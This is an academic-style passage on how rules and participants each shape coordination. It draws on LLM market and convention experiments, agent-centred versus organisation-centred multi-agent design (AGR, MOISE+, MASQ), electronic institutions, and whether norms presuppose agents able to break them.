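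Participants who can change their behaviour may not keep bidding at random. Wright and Wellman, in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, started from markets where each trader used the best of a few random strategies. They then had a program search by trial and error, and it found strategies that earned more. So even if a market of random traders is efficient, self-interested traders may not keep trading that way.

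### Where the rules leave little choice

The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn offered a general explanation for results of this kind in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994). Rational-choice theory explains what people do by assuming that they choose the best means to their goals. Satz and Ferejohn argued that it works best where the social structure leaves people little choice. For example, it explains firms in competitive markets better than it explains shoppers, because a firm that ignores profit goes bankrupt, while a shopper who chooses badly faces no comparable penalty. If they are right, the theory's successes are weak evidence about how people think, since an economist could predict the efficiency of random traders quite well by treating them as rational.

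Their view also suggests that the participants should matter more when the rules leave more open. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, provides a rough check, because he changed both the rules and the participants. Four buyers had values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85, so that the best three trades yielded 120. Language models took all eight parts. The values, costs and payoff instructions never changed, but the agents traded under one of five rules:

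- In a call market everyone submits a sealed price, and the software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- In a posted-offer market sellers post prices and each buyer picks one or passes.
- In a posted-bid market buyers post prices and each seller picks one or passes.
- In a continuous double auction agents arrive once per period, in random order, and can accept a standing offer or post their own.
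- In bilateral bargaining the software pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each side names one price.

Chupilkin ran ten five-period markets for each combination of rule and model. His software enforced the no-loss rule by adjusting any price that broke it. Efficiency, in percent, was as follows.

| Trading rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
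| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Posted offer | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bid | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

In the call market, where the software does the matching, three of the four models scored above 90%. In the double auction and in bargaining, where agents must judge when to accept or what a stranger will agree to, the best and worst models were about 50 points apart. This fits Satz and Ferejohn's view fairly well, although the smallest gap, 20 points, was in the posted-offer market, where participants also have quite a lot to decide.

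In a standard decomposition of the variance among the table's twenty results, the rule accounts for about 32%, the model for 22% and the particular combination of the two for 46%. The last share is so large because the models rank differently under different rules. Gemini, for example, did best of the four in the call market and in bargaining but worst in the double auction. Nearly half of the variation therefore cannot be divided between rules and participants. These shares apply only to these five rules and four models, all from 2025, and they include some noise.

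The double auction's 71.5% efficiency can't fairly be compared with the 99% that random programs achieved, because Chupilkin's agents got one turn per period and could not keep trying. He ran no random traders under his own rules, so nobody knows how much of the models' efficiency depended on their intelligence.

The rules had an even larger effect on who gained. Buyers took 83.7% of the surplus when sellers posted the prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted them. Chupilkin suggests that the side posting prices made its offers attractive enough for the other side to accept, and so gave away most of the gains.

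### Rules that nobody wrote

In all of these experiments, somebody designed the rules beforehand. The case that coordination comes from the participants is stronger where nobody did. The philosopher David Lewis analysed such cases in *Convention* (1969). When a telephone call drops, one person should ring back and the other should wait, but it hardly matters which. If people notice that the original caller usually rings back, each has a reason to follow that pattern because they expect others to, so the practice continues without anyone having imposed it.

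The economist Andrew Schotter extended this idea to institutions in general in *The Economic Theory of Social Institutions* (1981), treating them as regularities that emerge when people repeatedly face the same problem. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), Peyton Young modelled how this could happen. Each player looks at a sample of recent encounters, chooses the best reply to what others did, and occasionally makes a mistake. Under suitable conditions the population settles on one convention for a long time, until enough mistakes coincide to shift it to another. On these accounts participants' behaviour produces the rules, so an explanation that starts from the rules leaves out how they arose.

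In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli looked for the same process among language models. In a typical run, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five encounters but wasn't told that it belonged to a population, and it earned nothing extra if everyone agreed.

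All four models tested nevertheless reached a single shared letter, three of them by about the fifteenth round, and so did groups of up to 200 agents. Who the participants were made little difference to whether a convention arose. A much older model called the naming game, whose agents follow a few mechanical steps, closely reproduced the pattern. So a convention can apparently arise among participants that, unlike Lewis's, don't reason about each other's expectations.

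Agents running Llama 3.1 had to choose between the letters Q and M, and at first they showed almost no preference, picking M 50.8% of the time. By their third encounter they picked M about 56% of the time, because they responded differently to mirror-image histories. After two failed matches, agents that had played M and then Q chose M next in 85% of cases, while those that had played Q and then M chose Q next in only 45%. Small differences like this accumulated until the group favoured M. Tests of the agents' first choices would have shown no bias, so replacing one model with another can change a group's conventions in ways that tests of single agents don't predict.

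Models also differed in how easily their conventions could be overturned. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter and counted how many it took to make the rest switch. The number needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions were spontaneous. They point to a rule in the simulation's code that narrows an agent's options to the last matching word, which makes further matches likely. They also suspect that the models' training data described such games. When they described the setup to fourteen models, most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move.

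Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models treat the game as having two players. Two players who matched would do best to stick with their letter, but if every pair in a population did so, different pairs would get stuck on different letters. The reply is persuasive about which letter wins and how minorities overturn it, since no textbook contains those results. It is less persuasive about the tendency to coordinate at all, which the models may well have learned from text. If so, an important part of the convention comes from the participants.

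### Growing a pattern from agents

Joshua Epstein, who builds computer models of societies (and is not the philosopher Brian Epstein), turned the individualist's demand into a research method he calls generative social science. In work from the late 1990s, he held that explaining how a social pattern emerges requires growing it, which means placing simulated individuals in an environment and letting them interact until the pattern appears. He did not consider this sufficient for an explanation, because many kinds of individual might produce the same pattern (the multiple realisability that holists rely on).

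Epstein's demand is useful because it exposes explanations that leave out how individuals could bring about the result. But models of random traders and naming-game agents meet it completely, producing an efficient market and a shared convention from individuals with almost no internal structure. The demand is a reason to include participants in a model, but the experiments suggest that for some patterns their characteristics hardly matter.

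### When the participants adapt, and when they don't

The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that participants may behave differently when the rules change, because people base their decisions on the policies they expect. A pattern measured under one policy may therefore not hold under another. Friedman's warning about inflation and unemployment was one instance of this general problem. Suppose a government once gave firms an unexpected tax credit for buying machines, and investment rose by a tenth. If it now offers the credit in every recession, firms may learn to delay their purchases until the next one, and the earlier rise will be a poor guide to the credit's effect.

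The same clerks may therefore behave differently under a new rule, and the substitution test has to allow for this. A manager who lowers the approval limit to $5,000 can't assume that requests will stay the same size. She needs at least a rough account of how requesters respond to limits, which is information about the participants that a list of roles doesn't include.

Lucas assumed that people notice a change and take advantage of it. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes participants who mostly didn't. Its simulation of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, had 100 language-model agents and 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts, bought food and talked, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could set. In one set of runs, a tourist arrived every two simulated hours on average; in another, six arrived every hour. Regmi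 and colleagues call this a twelvefold demand shock, but they compared separate two-week runs, so none of these agents experienced the increase.

Business revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busy runs as in the quiet ones. About 50% more businesses made a sale, and each of those took in about three times as much. Total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could easily be chance, and owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices in both quiet and busy runs. In a separate experiment, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each and still held 96.7% of it after 13 simulated days. Human households typically spend between a fifth and a half of a windfall.

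Prices in the town stay the same until an owner changes them, and agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions. In a double auction, nobody can trade unless someone names a price, so even random traders constantly produce new prices. Passive participants do much less harm under a rule that forces them to act. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that their starting menus made prices sticky by design, and that they have not separated this effect from the agents' passivity.

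Replacing Qwen3.8-27B, the model behind the agents, with gpt-oss-20b lowered median wealth by 23% and changed every other outcome compared, whereas removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy. Part of the difference may be due to competence, because gpt-oss-20b's economic actions failed about twice as often. More importantly, the comparison covers wealth and tool use but not wages or prices, so it doesn't show whether agents running on another model would have passed the tourists' money on to the workers.

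The agents' response to another rule suggests that passivity was at least part of the cause. The platform limited how many conversations an agent could be in, and as a result 97% of invitations to talk failed. In one run that Regmi and colleagues examined, agents received a readable message explaining why 3,894 times, but the rate at which they sent invitations did not measurably fall. Reminding the owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, while changing nothing else, could show whether the same passivity held down wages. Regmi and colleagues propose this experiment as a way to refute their own account, but have not tried it.

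## Can a multi-agent system be specified without describing its agents?

Economists who simulate markets can fix the rules and then test different kinds of trader. Engineers building a multi-agent system must decide what to specify first, and early designers mostly began with the agents.

In agent-centred design, the engineer specifies what each program believes, wants and does, and expects coordination to come from the programs' exchanges. Designers of KQML and FIPA ACL, two standard languages for messages between agents, treated a message as a speech act, such as informing or requesting, and defined its meaning through the mental states of the agents involved. Roughly, an approver informs the payer that an invoice is genuine only if the approver believes this and wants the payer to believe it too.

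Ferber and colleagues argued in 2003 that systems built this way had serious weaknesses. They traced these weaknesses to two assumptions behind the standards of FIPA, an industry association: that any agent may contact any other and use its services, and that each agent must work out for itself which others to deal with.

Suppose an engineer builds the purchasing office on these assumptions. Any program that knows the payer's address can send it a message claiming to be an approval, so the payer has to check who sent it. If five programmers write five payers, the office depends on five separate checks, and a fraudulent program can succeed by getting past the weakest. Every agent is also open to every other, whereas in ordinary software the engineer could put parts that work closely together into a module and make some of them invisible from outside.

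Ferber and colleagues also took up a complaint by the computer scientist Nicholas Jennings that nobody can reliably predict how such agents will interact, or infer the behaviour of the whole system from its parts. They noticed that the agents' freedom depends on a good deal of uniformity, because programs by different designers can work together only if they share a language and have similar internal designs.

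The complaints about security and modules concern who may contact whom. A platform could restrict contact and still run programs designed around beliefs and goals, so these complaints support adding structure, but they are weak reasons to leave beliefs and goals out of the specification. The complaint about uniformity is more relevant because, if beliefs define what a message means, every participant needs something that counts as a belief, which excludes a ten-line script.

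### Three principles

Organisation-centred design starts from roles, groups and rules. Ferber and colleagues proposed three principles for it:

- The organisational description covers what should happen and not how. It sets limits and expectations but contains no code for an agent to run.
- It leaves out the agents' minds, so that simple reactive programs and sophisticated planners can both take part.
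- It divides the system into groups. Members of a group interact freely, and outsiders cannot see what happens inside.

Groups are the main remedy for the weaknesses above. If 30 agents can all contact each other, there are 435 pairs that might interact in some unwanted way. Three separate groups of ten have 135 pairs, and a fourth group containing one delegate from each adds only three more. This makes the system easier to predict but not fully predictable, because members still interact freely within each group. Ferber and colleagues conclude that the main drawbacks disappear, but their reasons concern security and modules, not predictability.

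They support the principle about minds by comparing ant colonies with human enterprises. They argue that, from far enough away, nobody could tell whether either group acts on intentions or merely reacts. That may be true while the rules stay the same. But a manager can lower an approval limit by telling her clerks, and nobody can give an ant colony a new rule in a similar way. Ants and clerks may therefore fit the same description of roles but differ in whether a new description would change what they do.

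### Agents, groups and roles

Ferber and colleagues formalise their principles in a small model called Agent/Group/Role (AGR). In this model, member(x,g) means "agent x is a member of group g", plays(x,r,g) means "x plays role r in g", and x.send(y,m) means "x sends message m to y". A group structure is the template for a group and lists its roles. The model has five axioms, the first of which was given in symbols earlier.

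(a) Every agent belongs to at least one group.

(b) Two agents can communicate only if they share a group:

∀m:Message, ∀x,y:Agent, x.send(y,m) ⇒ ∃g:Group, member(x,g) ∧ member(y,g)

(c) Each agent has at least one role in a group. The printed formula is

∀x:Agent, ∀g:Group ⇒ ∃r:Role, plays(x,r,g)

(d) Playing a role in a group makes an agent a member of that group:

∀x:Agent, ∀r:Role, ∀g:Group, plays(x,r,g) ⇒ member(x,g)

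(e) The structure of a group defines the roles that agents play in it:

∀x:Agent, ∀r:Role, ∀g:Group, plays(x,r,g) ⇒ ∃s:GroupStructure, GStruct(g,s) ∧ roleIn(r,s)

where GStruct(g,s) means that g has the structure s, and roleIn(r,s) that s includes the role r.

The condition that should come before the arrow in (c) is missing. Read literally, (c) most naturally means that every agent plays some role in every group. By (d), every agent would then be a member of every group, and (b) would no longer keep any two agents apart. The same line appears in a November 2002 draft by Ferber and colleagues, so the mistake is probably theirs and not the publisher's.

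The missing condition is that the agent belongs to the group:

∀x:Agent, ∀g:Group, member(x,g) ⇒ ∃r:Role, plays(x,r,g)

In words, every member of a group has some role in it. Together with (d), this implies that agents belong to exactly those groups in which they play a role. The verbal statement could also be read as requiring only that each agent play a role somewhere, but that would make (a) redundant, because (d) already implies that any agent with a role belongs to a group.

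### The purchasing office in the model

Two groups are enough to model the purchasing office. The group Approvals has the roles of requester and approver, and the group Payments has the roles of releaser and payer. The agent that approves requests belongs to both groups. Roles in this model are local to a group, so the agent needs a second role in Payments, where it acts as the releaser and tells the payer that a request has been approved.

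The requester and the payer share no group, so by (b) they can't exchange messages. A payer doesn't need to check whether a message comes from outside Payments, because only members of Payments can send it messages.

It also makes joining a problem, because a new agent that belongs to neither group can't write to their members to ask for admission. Ferber and colleagues solve this with an entrance group, which any agent may enter as a candidate. A gatekeeper there checks whether the candidate meets the requirements and, if so, authorises it to join the main group.

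The model also has two kinds of constraint between roles. Under a correspondence constraint, an agent that plays one role automatically plays another, as when the delegate of a small group becomes its representative in a larger one. Under a dependence constraint, an agent may take one role only if it already has another, as when only a researcher in a laboratory may become its director. The purchasing office could use both:

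Role('approver', Approvals) → Role('releaser', Payments)

Role('releaser', Payments) requires Role('approver', Approvals)

The correspondence makes every approver a releaser, and the dependence keeps everyone else out of that role.

Neither kind of constraint can express the ban on approving one's own request. An office with a single agent that plays every role in both groups satisfies all the axioms, with (c) corrected. It also satisfies every possible correspondence and dependence, because each of these amounts to "whoever plays this role also plays that one". Yet this agent approves its own requests, so no list of such constraints can enforce the ban. Ferber and colleagues also let designers limit how many agents may play a role, but an office with exactly one requester and exactly one approver may still have the same agent in both roles.

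Their main example, a conference's process for reviewing papers, has the same gap. They point out that one agent may be a committee member, manage the reviews in an evaluation group and submit a paper as an author. The two kinds of constraint would not stop that agent from managing the reviews of its own paper.

An engineer could fill the gap by adding a formula:

∀x:Agent, ∀g:Group, ¬(plays(x,'requester',g) ∧ plays(x,'approver',g))

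This formula doesn't mention beliefs or goals, so the model's difficulty with the ban is not a reason to describe agents' minds. The difficulty arises because Ferber and colleagues, who were aiming for one of the smallest possible organisational models, chose too small a vocabulary for this rule and left norms for later work.

### How MOISE+ expresses the ban

MOISE+ is a richer organisational model whose specifications have a structural part for roles and groups, a functional part for goals and plans, and a deontic part for obligations and permissions. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) illustrates the model with a football team.

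In the structural part, two roles are incompatible unless the designer declares otherwise. The team's leader may also be a defender, for example, only because the specification includes

leader ⋈ back

where ⋈ means that an agent playing the role on the left may also play the role on the right. An engineer who lists requester and approver and writes nothing about their compatibility has therefore already kept the same agent from playing both.

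This is slightly stricter than the original ban, which allows an approver to request something as long as somebody else approves it. To match the original ban exactly, the engineer could create a separate group for each request, keeping the two roles incompatible within a group but declaring them compatible between groups.

She does have to be careful, because compatibility is transitive. Suppose the office is short of staff, and she lets requesters also act as payers and payers also act as approvers:

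requester ⋈ payer, payer ⋈ approver

It follows that requester ⋈ approver, which removes the ban. MOISE+ therefore cannot express an office that allows the other two combinations within a group but forbids this one.

The structural part also contains links between roles. An acquaintance link lets an agent hold information about another, a communication link lets it send messages to the other, and an authority link lets it give the other orders. An authority link implies a communication link, which in turn implies an acquaintance link. In the office, the requester needs a communication link to the approver, and the approver needs an authority link to the payer.

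The functional part breaks a goal down into smaller ones. For the office, it could be

settled = requested, (refused | paid)

paid = approved, transferred

A comma means one goal comes after another, and the vertical bar means exactly one of the two alternatives happens. The designer then groups goals into missions that agents can commit to. Here, m1 contains settled and requested, m2 contains refused and approved, and m3 contains paid and transferred.

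The deontic part connects roles to missions:

per(requester, m1, Any)

obl(approver, m2, Any)

obl(payer, m3, Any)

Here "per" stands for permission, "obl" for obligation, and "Any" means that the permission or obligation holds at all times. The requester may start the process but doesn't have to, and once it has started, the others must do their parts. Hübner and colleagues give their goalkeeper the same power to start an attack. Permissions and obligations can specify times but not amounts of money, so the engineer would have to express the $10,000 limit another way, perhaps by writing this plan only for smaller purchases and giving nobody a mission for larger ones.

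The approver's mission includes refusing as well as approving. If it contained only "approved", the approver would have a duty to approve every request, including forged ones. With both goals, the approver must decide, but the specification doesn't determine which decision is right.

Hübner and colleagues expected this. They say an organisation's structure limits agents to a smaller set of behaviours, only some of which serve the system's purpose. They leave the agents to move from the unhelpful behaviours to the helpful ones, and offer the plans in the functional part as an aid.

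They also kept the parts separate to make the organisation easier to revise. An organisation can make a system rigid, and its designers may need to revise it when circumstances change. Designers can replace a plan without changing the roles, and then only have to adjust the obligations and permissions that connect the two.

### One game, two teams

In *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems*, Jensen (2010) compared the two approaches by using each to build a team for the same game, his version of Bomberman. Two teams move through a maze of walls and boxes and drop bombs. A team wins by blowing up all its opponents.

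*A Comparison of Organization-Centered and Agent-Centered Multi-Agent Systems* (Jensen and Villadsen, 2013) describes two teams that had similar abilities and differed mainly in how they used them. The agent-centred team was written in Jason, a system for programming an agent as a set of plans, each with an event that triggers it and a condition under which it applies. The organisation-centred team used J-MOISE+, which connects Jason agents to a MOISE+ organisation. In this team, explorers were obliged to explore the map, while destroyers were obliged to kill enemies and permitted to search for them.

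Jensen worried that comparing the teams' overall success might only show which had the better strategy, so he instead compared the approaches on seven measures: source code structure, development speed, performance, error handling, debugging, scenario complexity and the number of agents. His findings are mostly a programmer's observations.

He judged the agent-centred team better for this game because its agents reacted faster, adapted more easily and were more robust. For example, an agent-centred explorer picked a new destination as soon as it reached the last one. An explorer in the organisation reported meeting its goal to a special agent that managed the organisation, then waited for the next goal. The organisational team also had to set up a new plan after each round of exploration before it could continue, and such delays matter when bombs are going off.

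Jensen attributes the result partly to this communication overhead, and thinks the organisation-centred team might do just as well without it. That seems plausible, because an organisation doesn't need a central manager. In *From Multi-Agent to Multi-Organization Systems*, Wester-Ebbinghaus, Moldt and Köhler-Bußmeier describe software for running MOISE+ organisations in which one manager handles every request to take a role or commit to a mission. They acknowledge that central management risks bottlenecks and slow responses. They contrast this software with SONAR, where each position in the organisation has its own managing agent, which has information only about its own tasks and the positions it deals with. The explorers' delay may therefore be a fault of one implementation of organisation-centred design.

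Organisation-centred design made some of the programming easier. With Jason alone, Jensen had trouble getting agents to move correctly from one goal to the next, and he could test this only by running the whole system. J-MOISE+ handled these transitions automatically. But it required longer code, including plans that only reported that a goal was complete. An agent could also find out whether it was allowed to join a group only by trying, and if it failed, it couldn't work out why.

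He concluded that an explicit organisation is worth the effort when a system has a complex structure, as in conference reviewing, where some agents depend on the results of others. It adds little to a personal software assistant, or to a large number of sensors that each do one fixed job. Jensen and Villadsen add that roles can hinder agents. Without roles, an agent that sees another on a busy road can move it to safety, but if only rescuers may move other agents, the first agent must join the organisation and take on that role before it can help.

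Jensen and Villadsen call these results "not decisive", since they come from a single game and one tool for each approach. More importantly, the same developers controlled all the agents, knew how many there were, gave them a common goal and did not consider agents that violate their obligations. Ferber and colleagues were most concerned with open systems, which programs written by outsiders can enter. Outside programs posed little risk to an agent-centred team in a closed game, so the comparison hardly tested the main advantages of organisation-centred design.

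### How independent of the agents is it?

Jensen's organisation-centred team was also made of Jason agents, with beliefs and plans. The organisational description specified when an explorer should look for an unexplored area, but someone still had to write the plan for finding one. Ferber and colleagues allow for this, since they only postpone the work on agents. It is harder to determine how much about the agents is already assumed in the organisational description.

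AGR assumes more about agents than the remark about ants suggests. An agent must request a role, and a group forms only when an agent requests it. A candidate must show the gatekeeper acceptable qualifications, and the gatekeeper must be able to judge them. Ants do none of these things. An engineer could attach a small program to each simple agent to make the requests, much as the MOISE+ software described by Wester-Ebbinghaus and colleagues gives every agent a go-between. But she would then be adding the abilities that the organisation requires of its agents.

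A group's communication language can also bring mental states back into the specification. Ferber and colleagues suggest putting all agents that communicate in FIPA ACL into one group, but they had presented FIPA ACL as a product of the approach that defines messages by what agents believe and want. Their model usefully confines that approach to one group, but its members still need something like beliefs if their messages are to mean what the standard requires. The engineer could avoid this by defining each message by its public effects, so that "approved", for example, means that the payer now has a duty to pay.

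A more serious difficulty is that very different agents can fit the same role. An approver who accepts every request and one who refuses every request both fulfil the mission m2, but neither is useful to the office. The engineer can respond by adding duties, such as comparing the supplier's bank details with a register. Each new duty describes behaviour that others can check. As long as she can keep adding such duties, she never has to describe the agents' internal workings.

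The engineer can't always ignore how the agents work. Suppose the approver must decide whether a new machine is worth its price. If nobody can write down a rule for this, the specification can only require good judgement, and the engineer has to find an agent that has it. She might test candidates on past purchases without a theory of how they think. But if the next purchases are unlike the past ones, her tests will be a poor guide unless she knows something about why the successful candidates succeeded. A description of the role gives her little help in predicting which agent will fill it well.

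Wester-Ebbinghaus and colleagues put the opposite view strongly when they write that in formal organisations, rationality resides in the social structure and not in the individual participants. This fits the $12,000 request, which gets stuck in the office whoever the clerks are, but not the decision about the machine. A well-designed structure may ensure that somebody makes that decision, but it can't ensure that the decision is good.

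Hübner and colleagues are more cautious. They note that MOISE+ has no command for creating an agent to fill a role, because they regard agents as autonomous programs that join an organisation and decide to follow its rules. They do not cover how an agent makes that decision. For obligations to have any effect, a designer therefore needs either agents disposed to follow them or a way to deal with agents that don't.

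### What MASQ put back

Ferber later came to think that groups and roles were not enough. Ferber, Stratulat and Tranier, in *Towards an Integral Approach of Organizations in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that a genuine organisational approach must also take account of the environment and of institutions. They extend AGR into a model called MASQ, short for Multi-Agent System based on Quadrants, which divides a system along two lines, individual or collective and interior or exterior:

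| | Individual | Collective |
|---|---|---|
| Interior | Minds, which reason and decide | Culture: shared interpretations, norms and knowledge |
| Exterior | Bodies and their behaviour | The environment and the organisations that structure it |

A body connects a mind to the space in which it acts. Ferber, Stratulat and Tranier treat a role as a social body, because it lets a mind act in an organisation much as a physical body lets it act in a room. In the purchasing office, the approver's judgement belongs to its mind, while its account and power to release money belong to its role. One mind could have several social bodies.

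The environment matters because agents don't fully control the effects of their actions. If two payers each send $6,000 at the same moment from an account that holds $10,000, the result depends on how the bank handles simultaneous payments, which neither the agents nor their roles define. The organisation also needs a platform to run on. MadKit, which was built around AGR, has a central program that admits agents to groups, records their roles and allows only members of the same group to interact.

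MASQ gives minds a place in the model but still doesn't describe them. *A Formal Model of Agent Interaction Based on MASQ*, a later mathematical version, deliberately keeps the internal architecture of minds generic, along with the laws of the environment and of institutions. An engineer can fill in each of them as her system requires. Ferber, Stratulat and Tranier broadened the early programme but kept its principle about minds. They still define organisation-centred systems as ones whose organisations impose no constraints on how agents think.

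Culture is the part that AGR most clearly lacked, and it helps to explain the forged invoice. Suppose the requester took "approved" to mean that the approver had checked everything, while the approver meant only that the amount was within the limit. From a list of roles, the engineer could see that nobody had a duty to check suppliers, but not that each clerk thought another had done it. She can fix the office by giving somebody that duty, without describing the clerks' beliefs, but she needs those beliefs to explain why no clerk noticed that the duty was missing.

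## Do rules presuppose agents that could break them?

An obligation in a MOISE+ specification has no effect by itself. Some researchers go further and argue that rules only make sense for agents that can decide whether to follow them. If they are right, an engineer who describes an office purely by its rules has already assumed that its members have some internal way of making that decision.

The argument uses the word "norm" for a rule about what participants ought to do:

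- Premise 1: a norm directs those who could do otherwise.
- Premise 2: a participant that cannot deviate is constrained, not directed.
- Premise 3: institutions consist of norms.
- Conclusion: an institution presupposes participants with norm autonomy, who can decide whether to comply.

The first two premises are little more than definitions. A locked door doesn't forbid anyone to enter, and a program that can't send more than $10,000 isn't obeying a limit. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, likewise holds that something is a norm only if it can be violated.

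A participant can break a rule without having norm autonomy. Suppose a bug makes the payer's script pay the same invoice twice. The script has broken the rule against double payments, and the office can detect this and recover the money, but the script never decided anything.

Castelfranchi's account of how norms work, which he developed partly with the cognitive scientist Rosaria Conte, would close this gap. In this account, an agent accepts a norm when it believes that an authority wants everyone in a certain position to do something, recognises that it is in that position, and adopts the goal of doing it for that reason. Conforming by accident doesn't count. In Castelfranchi's example, a pregnant woman on a bus wants a passenger's seat and thinks she has a right to it. If he gets up because the bus has reached his stop, she gets the seat, but he hasn't acknowledged her right. If he gets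 up out of pity, she owes him gratitude, which she would not owe for something that was hers by right.

Accepting a norm also has practical effects. Castelfranchi thinks that people who accept a norm for a whole class of people start to care whether others keep it. A clerk who accepts the ban on approving one's own requests may object when a colleague ignores it, but a script that never approves its own requests will not. This is a good reason to want participants who accept norms, but it doesn't show that every institution needs them.

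### An institution run by software

Regimentation makes a rule impossible to break, while enforcement leaves it breakable and relies on detecting and penalising violations. If an institution could regiment all its rules, its members would coordinate without choosing to comply.

Researchers in Barcelona built software for institutions of roughly this kind, which they call electronic institutions. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) describes them as defining the rules of the game for a society of agents. An engineer specifies the institution in a graphical language called ISLANDER, and a program called AMELI runs it. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (*AMELI*, 2004) designed the program to run any such specification, whether for an auction or a purchasing office.

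*Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, 2007) sets out the parts of a specification, which an engineer could use to build the purchasing office.

1. She defines a vocabulary, the roles and the kinds of speech act that agents may use, such as requesting or declaring. Every message has the form ι(speaker, hearer, φ, t), where ι is the kind of speech act, φ is the content and t is the time.
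2. She specifies scenes. A scene is a conversation between roles, drawn as a set of states with arrows between them. Each arrow carries a pattern that a message must match to move the scene from one state to the next. She also sets how many agents may play each role in the scene.
3. She connects the scenes into a network, called a performative structure, which determines how agents in each role may move between scenes. A requester might go from the approval scene to the exit, for example, while the approver goes on to the payment scene.
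4. When the institution runs, AMELI attaches a program called a governor to each agent. The agent sends its messages to the governor, which forwards a message only if it matches an arrow leading out of the scene's current state.

The approval scene needs only three arrows:

start → [requester asks approver for a payment] → pending

pending → [approver approves] → approved

pending → [approver refuses] → refused

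If the approver sends an approval before anyone has made a request, no arrow leading out of "start" matches it, so the governor doesn't forward it. The approver doesn't need to know that a rule exists, and nobody needs to know how the approver works. Even a program that sends approvals at random can't get one forwarded before a request.

This is a clear case of coordination without any choice to comply. Defenders of the argument can reply that AMELI's rules are not really norms, and Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2006) agree in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* that for the agent a regimented norm "is just a fact". But defenders who reply this way must give up premise 3, because if regimented rules aren't norms, a lasting system of rules can govern how participants interact without consisting of norms.

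Under regimentation, a governor can stop an agent from sending a forbidden message, but it can't make an agent send a required one. If the approver never answers, the scene stays in "pending" forever. The institution can sometimes act in the agent's place. Grossi and colleagues mention institutions that collect a deposit from each agent on entry and later use it to pay the agent's bills. That works because any payment of the right amount will do, but it doesn't work for judging whether a machine is worth buying.

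### Leaving some rules breakable

Aldewereld and colleagues thought that the existing software limited agents' autonomy too severely, and proposed an extension that lets agents break some rules. The institution first detects violations. For an obligation to send message i when condition C holds, the test is

(C ∧ ¬uttered(s,w,i)) → ⊥

where s is the scene, w its state and ⊥ marks a violation. A second kind of formula then obliges an enforcing agent to respond. In their example, an agent smokes where smoking is illegal, and an enforcer must reduce its credit by 50. Both formulas refer only to what agents have observably done, because Aldewereld and colleagues assume that an institution can neither see nor control what happens inside its members.

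Grossi and colleagues use chess to show how much the choice between regimentation and enforcement matters, even when the rules stay the same. In most electronic chess, the software makes it impossible to move a rook diagonally. If players can instead make any move, but a flawless referee notices and reacts to every illegal one, a player can make an illegal move on purpose, perhaps to distract the opponent. If the referee misses some violations, as ordinary referees do, players also have more reason to care about trust, and a player can earn the opponent's trust by never cheating.

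Breakable rules can also be more practical. A postal service could prevent disputes over damaged parcels by making every courier wait while the customer opens the parcel and confirms its condition, but deliveries would be slow and customers would always have to be at home. In the purchasing office, a breakable limit lets the approver authorise an urgent repair and answer for it afterwards.

Enforcement raises a new problem, because it consists of further norms. Grossi and colleagues give an example based on organ transplants. One norm forbids the transplant organisation to use racial data when allocating organs, a second requires an inspector to make random checks every two months, and a third requires a fine if the hospital has used such data. The inspector may neglect the checks, so the second norm needs enforcing too. If S is the set of norms, then

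Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))

The designer regiments some of the norms, making them impossible to break, and adds checks and reactions to enforce the rest. Unless she regiments those checks and reactions too, she has to treat them the same way, and so on. The process stops only when she regiments everything on some level or leaves violations on that level unpunished.

In human institutions, enforcement usually ends with people whom nobody else sanctions. Nobody fines a supreme court for ignoring the law, for example, so if its judges follow the law, they must have some reason other than a sanction. This supports Castelfranchi's view that norms can't work through sanctions alone, at least for institutions whose final enforcers are people.

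Grossi and colleagues expected electronic institutions to stop in the first way after one level, because designers can program the enforcers, whereas police officers have private goals. They added that this might change if institutions hired outside agents as enforcers. An office that uses a language model to check for violations is close to that situation, even if it hires no outside agents. Its engineer writes the model's instructions but can't assume the model will follow them perfectly, so she needs either a further check or some reason to trust it.

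### Rules that nobody can break

Premise 3 also doesn't account for rules that don't tell anybody what to do. The philosopher John Searle called some rules constitutive and gave them the form "X counts as Y in context C". One such rule makes the approver's click count as an approval. Nobody can violate it, because a click by anyone else is not an approval.

Constitutive rules create powers. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, who studied the logic of such rules, distinguished the power to bring about an institutional result from permission to do so. Suppose a manager tells the approver not to approve anything on Fridays, but he approves a request one Friday. He has broken her instruction, yet the approval may still be valid and the payer may still have to pay. The rule that makes his approval valid, unlike her instruction, does not presuppose that he could disobey it.

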